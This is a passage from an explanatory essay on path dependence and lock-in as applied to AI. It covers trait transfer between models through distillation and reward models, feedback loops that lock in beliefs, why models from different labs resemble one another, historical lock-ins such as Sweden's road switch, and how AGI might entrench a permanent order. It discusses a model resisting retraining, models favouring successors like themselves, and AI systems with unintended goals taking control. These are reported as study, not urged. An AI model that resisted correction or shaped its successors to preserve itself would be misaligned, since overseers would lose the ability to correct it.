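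How long a disposition lasts depends on how much of it each generation passes on. Suppose one model is 10 percentage points more obedient than its developer's methods would otherwise make it. If each generation passes on half of that difference, 0.3 points remain in the fifth successor. If each passes on 90 percent, 5.9 points remain in the fifth and about 0.15 in the fortieth. The difference is permanent only if each generation passes on all of it or amplifies it. So evidence that models inherit some of a disposition doesn't establish equilibrium dependence, although a difference passed on at 90 percent could matter for years.

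### What earlier assistants leave on the web

Tice and colleagues describe the effect of pretraining text about AI as self-fulfilling, because a model may learn to behave as people expect AI to behave. A disposition would pass from one model to the next this way only if an assistant's behaviour changed what people write about AI, and that writing then changed the next model. Their experiment tested only whether text about AI changes a model trained on it.

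Dispositions can also pass between different companies' models this way. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many leading models probably learn from overlapping collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl. A well-known assistant could therefore influence competitors' models as much as its own successors.

Training models on text written by assistants may amplify common dispositions at the expense of unusual ones, as happens when customers copy the majority. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, cites research in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text lost the rarest kinds of output first. But those results concern the variety of a model's output, and dispositions such as obedience or honesty may not follow the same pattern.

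### Training on another model's answers

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can pass on more than the developer intended. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a result that Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. Cloud's team gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the animal. A student trained on the numbers acquired the same preference, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

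The explanation from Cloud's team assumes that both models start from the same weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by Δ, and let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The two models' outputs on the number lists then differ by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this direction and Δ is |JΔ|², which can't be negative. Learning to copy the numbers therefore tends to move the student toward the teacher in other respects too. If the models start from different weights, J differs between them and the argument no longer applies.

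In the original experiments, the preference did not pass between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that it can sometimes pass between such models, but much more weakly. They used small models, mostly with 160 million weights, and counted a run as a clear transfer if the student was more likely to name the animal than any student in the comparison group.

| What the teacher and student have in common | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
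|---|---|---|
| They are copies of the same pretrained model | 97 percent | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47 percent | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not the starting weights | 16 percent | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19 percent | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and they have different designs | 14 percent | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a cat-loving version of Qwen, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer between different models is weaker because much of the signal depends on features specific to one model.

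So a developer that pretrains a new model from scratch largely breaks this link, while one that keeps fine-tuning the same pretrained model does not. Developers do both. According to Parikh, DeepSeek made V3-0324 by giving its existing V3 model new post-training, including training on the answers of a related reasoning model.

Other kinds of distillation depend less on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. A developer can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of on finished text. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and that transfer between copies of the same model was not consistently better. Much of the effect disappeared when they removed animal names from the probabilities, so a good part of the signal was explicit.

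Dispositions closer to an assistant's character can also pass from one model to another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three student models learned only unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, from teachers trained on opinions. On average, all three moved toward their teachers' values. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher was instructed to identify as GPT. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's outputs ranked GPT first among possible identities, although the researchers had removed every mention of the names.

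These experiments measure a single step from teacher to student, usually right after training. A real successor would then receive a great deal of other training. Earlier tests of preference optimization and rebound suggest that the effect of this later training would depend on whether it opposed the inherited trait.

### Models that help build their successors

A model can influence its successor by writing training examples for it, as with the Alpaca dataset, or by scoring its answers, as reward models do during preference optimization. Christian (2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Those built on Llama favoured agency, roughly the pursuit of one's own goals, and those built on Gemma favoured communion, roughly connection with other people. The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical,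 and Christian traced it to the underlying pretrained models.

A company that scores its new models with a reward model built on an old one may therefore pass on some of the old model's values. The effect is probably small with ordinary data, because the better and worse answers to a question seldom express different opinions, as Bhatia and colleagues found in *Value Drifts*. It could be larger when the answers express different values and nobody checks the scores.

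If AI systems do more of the research, they could also choose the next model's training data or draft the description of its character, and they might favour a successor like themselves. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether models prefer to keep their current identity. A model could identify with its weights, a single conversation, all of its running copies, its character, or the line of models it belongs to. Douglas and colleagues gave a model one of these identities in its instructions, described several alternatives, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale how much it would like to switch to each. An identity is stable by this measure if models given it prefer it to the alternatives.

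The models responded very unfavorably to a self-contradictory version of the weights identity. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a coherent identity is easier for a text predictor to represent. They argue that several identities could be stable and that people's choices about AI now will partly determine which ones future models can reach.

A later extension of the test used contradictory versions of several identities and found large differences between models. All five models tested gave the coherent versions higher ratings on average. But when a contradictory identity was in the model's instructions, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the rest. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this effect, since they preferred the identity in their instructions in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, though it sometimes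 defended them as a sign of real uncertainty. GPT-5.2 gave its highest ratings to a minimal description of itself.

At least by this measure, an identity can therefore be stable without being coherent, and some models favour whichever identity came first. If such models chose their successors' training, this preference would help an early identity survive. But the identities in these tests came from instructions that a developer could quickly rewrite, and a high rating doesn't show that a model would try to pass its identity on.

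### Users whose beliefs return as data

Assistants influence what people believe, and developers train later models on what people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could lock in false beliefs. In their model, one AI and a group of users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and reports an estimate to the AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it includes their own reports, so they count the same measurements more than once.

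Whether the errors fade depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, and n the number of users. Everyone eventually reaches the true value if

n·λ₁·λ₂ ≤ 1

and otherwise they almost surely never do, however many measurements they take.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. If both weights are 0.2, it is 4, so the weight of existing beliefs quadruples every two rounds. Each measurement then counts a quarter as much as one taken two rounds earlier. The first two rounds end up supplying about three quarters of the total weight, so chance errors in them are never corrected. This is close to Page's urn in which the first draw fixes the colour of half the balls.

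Having hundreds of millions of users may not make the condition easy to meet, because Qiu and colleagues note that people and systems usually give each person's opinion less weight as the group grows. Fact-checking and other outside sources of information also work against lock-in. The AI in this model begins with no opinion of its own, so the lasting error comes from the users' early evidence. An assistant's early character could last by the same process only if it became one of the beliefs in circulation, perhaps as a public expectation of how assistants should behave.

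Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Each copy repeatedly consult​ed an authority, played by the same model, that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the range. In the run about American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions began in two opposing camps and were almost uniform after 200 rounds. However, the agents received no new evidence and shared one model's tendencies. If reruns always ended on the same side, the model's preferences would explain the result better than the agents' early opinions.

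For evidence from real people, the researchers analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations from one year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety declined over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downward after all three switches to a new version of either model that they could test. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant.

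Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Other changes at about the same time could have caused them. A new version that answers differently may also change what people type next even if its developer trained it on none of their conversations. The drops therefore suggest that models influence users, but they can't show that users' beliefs then shaped later models through training. A loss of variety is also much weaker than lock-in. Qiu and colleagues propose a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some people, which would settle whether the answers influence users. To test the whole proposed loop, a developer would also have to vary which users' data went into the next model.

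Personal assistants raise a slightly different possibility, since each could hold its user to old values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose values move toward whatever current circumstances favour, at a rate w. The assistant keeps its own picture of the user's values, updates it at a rate λ, and pulls the user toward it with strength α. If circumstances change at a steady speed v and the user responds to nobody else, these rules imply that the user's values lag behind by

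(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With α at 0.2, the assistant triples the lag if λ is 0.1 and makes it 21 times as long if λ is 0.01. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could leave people with values that no longer suit their circumstances, and that they might not notice, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them. But if circumstances stop changing, the user and assistant in this simple case both catch up from any starting point. The early values only delay the outcome, so an assistant that updates faster would remove most of the problem.

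### Why different companies' models resemble one another

If dispositions spread through shared data, models from different companies should be more alike than their developers intended. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

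Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. They found that such pairs typically score about 0.7 for similarity, and 20 to 32 percent score above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares answers within each of 18 models as well as between models. The average distance between two answers was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. Answers from different models are therefore much closer together than random pairs, but about 74 percent further apart than answers from the same model.

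Parikh asked models for one-word answers so that he could count exact matches instead of measuring similarity. He gave 105 models 96 requests, usually eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers to "Name a tree", compared with 31 percent of first answers in an older survey of American students. When the request was to pick a word, 46 percent of answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories he could compare.

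Some preferences seem to be shared too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* makes models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, for example by asking which country's growing influence they would welcome more. Parikh reports that the resulting rankings are nearly identical across models. However, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same company tend to have similar priorities when values conflict, and that Claude models consistently emphasise ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. The comparison used cases on which models disagreed strongly, so it overstates how often such differences would appear.

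### A common optimum, common data or common methods

The models may be alike because one answer or disposition is best, because their training data derive from the same earlier sources, or because their developers use the same methods. These explanations have different implications for early choices.

| Explanation | What would support it | Would an early choice last? |
|---|---|---|
| Common optimum | Models still agree after training on different data with different methods, and models pushed away from the shared answer return to it | No |
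| Common ancestry in data | Agreement falls when developers remove earlier models' output from the training data | Yes, if enough passes on each time |
| Common training methods | Agreement falls when developers change the method but keep the data | Only while developers keep using the method |

To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the data or the method and see what happens. Agreement between models is consistent with each explanation, just as a record of success is consistent with either talent or path dependence.

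A common optimum can't explain all of the agreement between models. "Serendipity" is no better than other words. Wrong answers aren't optimal either, yet *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same one in multiple-choice tests, and that more accurate models do so more often. A common optimum is a more plausible explanation for agreement on dispositions that customers notice, such as helpfulness.

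Common ancestry has some direct support. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. Parikh traced the word "serendipity" in OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The pretrained version with 32 billion weights never gave the word in 199 answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14 percent. The word appeared in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and an invented random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. This suggests that the model picked up the word from the machine-written examples, but Parikh didn't remove them and retrain the model, and two smaller models never gave the word at any stage.

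Models also all learn from human writing, and agreement that comes from it would not depend on any early assistant. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained models ranked the panel's favourite answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Word frequency explains little of this, because the favourite was the most common word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

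Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how easily fine-tuning can change such a preference. They added metaphors to a set of about 950 training examples for a Llama model. One example of a metaphor the model already favoured raised its share to between 48 and 92 percent of answers, depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and 48 percent of the answers still compared time to a river. The model learned the implausible metaphor after between five and seven copies. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining. Since a few more copies were enough to introduce a new preference, those from pretraining seem to have an advantage that later training can overcome.

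Training methods also affect how conventional a model's answers are. In OLMo's larger model, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the panel's favourite from 23 to 54 percent, and later stages added only 3 or 4 points. Part of this increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. Parikh also tested 25 models that can reason before answering, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on.

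A better experiment would vary the causes separately. A developer could pretrain one model on text from before chatbots and another on recent text, then fine-tune copies of each on either human-written or machine-written examples, using more than one fine-tuning method. If the models trained on older text and human examples still shared an unusual preference, earlier assistants could not be its source.

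### Dispositions that changed between releases

Developers can deliberately change a disposition even when users and data favour the old one. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, some of the model's warmth carried over to its successors because of a decision the company could have made differently.

Parikh's 2026 measurements include changes that developers may not have intended. He measures in bits how unusual a model's answers are, and each additional bit means other models give those answers half as often. Anthropic's Claude models became more conventional over several releases, reaching 1.00 bits with Opus 4.5, but some later ones became less conventional again. Sonnet 5 scored 1.19 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, so the newer model's answers are about 1.7 times rarer. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models mostly became more conventional.

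DeepSeek provides the clearest comparison because V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model. They scored 1.61 and 3.23, and their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. DeepSeek had continued training V3.2 and used a new reinforcement learning recipe. Much of the change was in how widely the model varied its answers, since the gap shrank to about a third when Parikh asked for the most probable answers. He suspects that developers don't track this property when they prepare a release. Sharing a pretrained model did not prevent the change, and the change did not carry over to DeepSeek's next generation. The two V4 models scored 1.81 and 1.89, much closer to V3-0324 than to V3.2.

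## How lock-ins end, and whether AI could make one permanent

Standards that millions of people share are harder to change than the behavior of a single company's models, but many such lock-ins have ended. Sometimes everyone switches together. In other cases, a converter makes the rival systems compatible, or a new technology replaces them both. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could prevent such changes and make a lock-in permanent.

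### Moving everyone at once

Sweden was a real version of Arthur's island. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, while their neighbours drove on the right. David Baldwin, an American highway official who was in Stockholm for the change, describes it in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. Parliament had considered switching some 40 years earlier, but in a 1955 referendum 83 percent of voters chose to keep left. Cross-border traffic then grew from 1.5 million vehicles in 1955 to a predicted 15 to 20 million in 1970, and accidents involving foreign cars in Sweden and Swedish cars abroad grew even faster. In May 1963 parliament voted for the switch by almost six to one.

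A national commission then had four years to prepare. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, but bus doors were on the wrong side for driving on the right, so operators rebuilt about 3,500 buses and bought 4,000 new ones. Road crews put up about 220,000 signs and painted white lines for the new system while drivers still followed the old yellow ones. The planners decided not to have drivers practice driving on the right beforehand. In simulations, people who tried driving on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than people who had never tried it.

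Swedish drivers switched sides of the road at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967, after most of the country had stopped traffic for five hours. Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at busy crossings, and many pedestrians were still looking the wrong way weeks later. Fatal accidents stayed well below the seasonal average for the first two months, and lower speed limits may have helped. The switch cost over 600 million kronor, about $120 million or $60 per vehicle, and the government paid for nearly all of it with a special vehicle tax. Waiting had made the change far more expensive, even allowing for inflation. Baldwin lists earlier estimates of 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959.

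A coordinated switch needs a person or group that can move everybody at once, and a gain large enough to justify switching. Sweden's parliament had authority over every driver in the country, but the railways of the American South had to agree among themselves before they changed their gauge.

In some ways AI developers are better placed than Sweden was, since a few companies could change most assistants without having to rebuild physical equipment, as Sweden did with its buses. Public expectations might also adjust. Nearly two months after the switch, 57 percent of Swedes favoured it and only 20 percent opposed it. Some of them had probably changed their minds before 1967, but the 1955 vote was a poor guide to how people would feel about the new rule once they had it.

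However, no government has authority over every AI developer in the world, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Coordination can also lead to a worse outcome as easily as a better one, since a government able to make every assistant honest could also make them all loyal to itself.

### Making rivals compatible

In the 1880s, some American electricity companies supplied direct current and others alternating current. Motors built for one generally couldn't run on the other. Berg's *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry* (1988) summarises research by Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn on the rotary converter, which could turn either current into the other. Bradley patented it in 1887. David and Bunn call such devices gateway technologies because they connect parts of systems that would otherwise stay separate.

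The converter worked in both directions, but it helped alternating current more, because alternating current was cheaper to send over long distances. A company that had wired a city centre for direct current could use a converter to buy power from a distant alternating-current station without replacing its customers' equipment, so it had less reason to build more direct-current generators. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991) examines how the converter helped alternating current expand and drive out direct current in American power supply between 1890 and 1910.

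The model with g and k shows why a converter can break a lock-in. Suppose that it gives each user a fraction c of the benefit they would get from the other side's users if everyone had the same system. The feedback strength then falls from k to k(1 − c), and A keeps its users only while its share is above

(1 + g/(k(1 − c)))/2

With g = 1 and k = 4, this threshold is 62.5 percent without a converter and 75 percent with one that passes on half of the benefit. If the converter passes on more than three quarters, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so B wins from any starting point.

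The losing system may still survive where it works best. Direct current remained standard for trams and other urban transit, according to *AC vs. DC* on ETHW, an online history of engineering. Computers and phones also run on direct current internally, so every charger is a small converter (CleanTechnica, 2025). Berg adds that converters can reduce the incentive to agree on a single standard, because they let people manage without it.

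Converters help when incompatibility keeps people from switching. Tools that moved a user's saved memories to another assistant would make it easier to leave a company. A business with an obedient assistant could also get something close to a principled one by having a second model block harmful answers. But converters wouldn't remove a lock-in that came from law or public expectations. If an assistant helped a landlord frighten a tenant, people would be angry even if the landlord could have installed a filter.

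### Replacing the old system

VHS beat Betamax, but the DVD later replaced it, despite the huge stock of VHS recorders and tapes and the fact that neither VHS nor Betamax machines could play the new discs. Puffert mentions the DVD as a format that suppliers agreed on from the start, so an early lead could not decide between rivals.

A lock-in can also end because the established option stops working. Puffert cites Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby's research on farmers who control pests either with chemicals alone or partly with insects that eat the pests. Chemicals drifting in from neighbouring fields often make it impossible to rely on insects, so each farmer has a reason to do what the neighbours do. New pests, and pests that had become resistant to the chemicals, have sometimes broken these local lock-ins.

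A replacement ends a lock-in only if it attracts people away from the old network and doesn't carry over the feature that was locked in. Computers replaced typewriters almost completely but kept QWERTY. New AI models easily meet the first requirement, because users adopt them for their greater abilities. The second is doubtful, because developers can keep the old character, and new models may inherit some of it even if developers don't intend it. But if future systems learn in a very different way, today's dispositions could matter very little.

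### Outcomes that somebody protects

All these ways out of a lock-in, like the committed minorities in the naming game, work best when nobody powerful is trying to block them. Swedes kept driving on the left because changing was expensive, and they switched once the state had organised and paid for it. If typists could learn Dvorak overnight for free, nobody would try to stop them from switching. But if a new technology makes it easier to organise an opposition, a ruling party that has banned its rivals can respond by making opposition more dangerous. The ban could therefore last until the party lost power or changed its mind.

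An AI disposition could persist because changing it would be inconvenient or because something protects it. An assistant might stay obedient, for example, because its users have grown used to that. A government could also protect the assistant's obedience by punishing any developer that altered it, or the assistant itself could resist retraining.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about protected outcomes. He objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because the effect is much the same if rulers could change society but never do. He prefers the definition in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). By that definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards.

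This definition is broader than lock-in through switching costs. It covers human extinction, for example, where switching costs play no part. It also fits Arthur's market, where A's chance of winning starts at two in three and becomes either 0 or 1 when the market reaches a barrier. But it excludes the population of ten that stays at A for about 1,000 periods before moving to B, because a forecaster would have known from the beginning that B would prevail.

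### How AI could keep an order in place

Rulers have often wanted their arrangements to last forever, but they have had to rely on people, who die, disagree and sometimes rebel. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could free rulers from relying on people. They claim that this would make a lasting order feasible, but leave open how likely anyone is to build one.

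MacAskill describes how AI might make a lock-in permanent. A dominant government or company writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It gives that AGI control of the police and army, or staffs them with other AI systems loyal to the same constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and regularly reloads the original to check whether the working copies' goals have changed.

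Redundancy would make random changes very unlikely to matter. Suppose that five copies vote on every important decision, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of having drifted from its original values. The chance that a majority has drifted is about one in 100,000, and with eleven copies it is about one in two billion. As with conventions, this protection fails when something affects every copy at once, and an argument that persuades one copy to abandon the constitution may persuade them all.

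Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this and suggest giving each copy the arguments in a different order and letting less-informed copies judge whether the others have been corrupted. If that didn't settle the matter, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from the argument, or even stop all philosophical inquiry that might change their values. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

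Minds that do not die could also preserve early values. MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with them. It is less clear how much death has prevented lock-in in the past. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that most dictators lose power in other ways.

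People's values could outlast them if they could design their successors. Developers can't yet pass a disposition on in full from one model to the next, so it may fade over many generations. A designer who could specify preferences exactly would prevent this fading. MacAskill points out that a dictator with this ability might not need repression, because nobody would want to rebel. Even without a dictator, people could end moral progress by giving every new mind the views accepted at the time.

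People might also lock in their own beliefs. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or make himself want to obey a particular teacher and never want to lose that desire. This would affect the distant future mainly if people who did this also kept power for a very long time.

MacAskill expects other developments to remove the usual sources of disruption. At what he calls technological maturity, people would have discovered essentially every possible technology, so no new one could make the old order irrelevant. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If settlers could easily defend other star systems, the first to claim them might keep them indefinitely.

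Leaders wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". But doubling each period isn't enough to make the order permanent. If the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in every period, its chance of surviving ten of them, or 10,230 years, is 35 percent, and it will almost surely fall eventually. If the risk also halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. The risks then add up to a finite total, as in Sandholm and Pauzner's growing populations.

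### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average, so on his estimate, much more of how well the long-run future goes will be settled by 2100. He expects most of this reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

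The estimate could be right without there being a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will have a value of either 0 or 100, with equal odds, so the variance is 2,500. If there is a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the outcome completely, and otherwise they change nothing, the expected variance falls by a third, to 1,667. It would fall by the same amount if events were certain to make one of the two outcomes about 79 percent likely without settling it.

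MacAskill offers the figure as his own view, and it depends on several other judgements. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100, and he thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would cause explosive technological and industrial growth. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up enormously, will start within ten years at over one in three. He expects this to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, and he expects its leaders to try to keep that position.

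He supports the last step with history. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such cases are good evidence that people with enough power would try to entrench their values, but much weaker evidence that anyone could do so for millions of years, which would require technology that nobody has built. The estimate also covers everything that might shape the future, including which countries dominate and who settles space, so the early dispositions of AI systems might account for only a small part of it.

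### Why the order might not last

Hardly anything people did thousands of years ago has had lasting effects that they could have predicted, and the same may be true of today's choices. MacAskill replies that past instability needn't continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually settles in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues argue more precisely that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should eventually enter one. But if that chance is 0.1 percent a year, the probability of entering one is 63 percent within 1,000 years and only about 7 percent by the end of this century. The argument therefore gives stronger support for eventual lock-in than for lock-in soon enough that today's choices determine what gets locked in.

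Early choices might also become unimportant if people stay in charge as AI becomes far more capable. Those people will know more than we do and have much better advisers, so they would have little reason to keep a bad choice just because a company made it in the 2020s. This is a strong objection to lock-in through switching costs, since very capable AI should make it easier to retrain models, rewrite software and coordinate a change.

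It is less convincing about protected outcomes, because "people stay in charge" could describe a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI army. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely than others to reconsider his values, since nobody could make him listen to opposing arguments. But Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, and that most people might reach similar views after enough reflection.

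The objection also makes a model's willingness to accept correction more important than its other dispositions. People can revise a system's character only if they can still retrain it, and a model that successfully resisted retraining could preserve all its other dispositions, including its manners and how honest it is.

Competition between several enforced orders might stop any of them from lasting. A reader commenting on the summary of MacAskill's essay asks whether AI institutions with conflicting values would still undergo natural selection. Finnveden and colleagues suggest they might not, if AI systems could pursue any goal equally well. In the earlier model, no set of values would then have a selective advantage, so g would be close to zero and the initial division of resources would matter much more. MacAskill adds that rivals could sign treaties for AI to enforce.

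These answers assume that people can give an AI system the goals they intend, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge is an unsolved problem. They argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because it could use slow and expensive methods and ban competing AI. If nobody solves the problem in time, they think AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in control, which could also be a lock-in.

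Discoveries could also disrupt an enforced order. An institution could avoid surprises by halting research, but it might then be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which is possible even with complete stagnation. Over billions of years, they consider an encounter with an alien civilisation the most likely way for a lock-in to end.

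They also suggest that people could use the same technology to build an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AGI might, for example, enforce a rule that elections must continue and that the winners may rewrite any other law.
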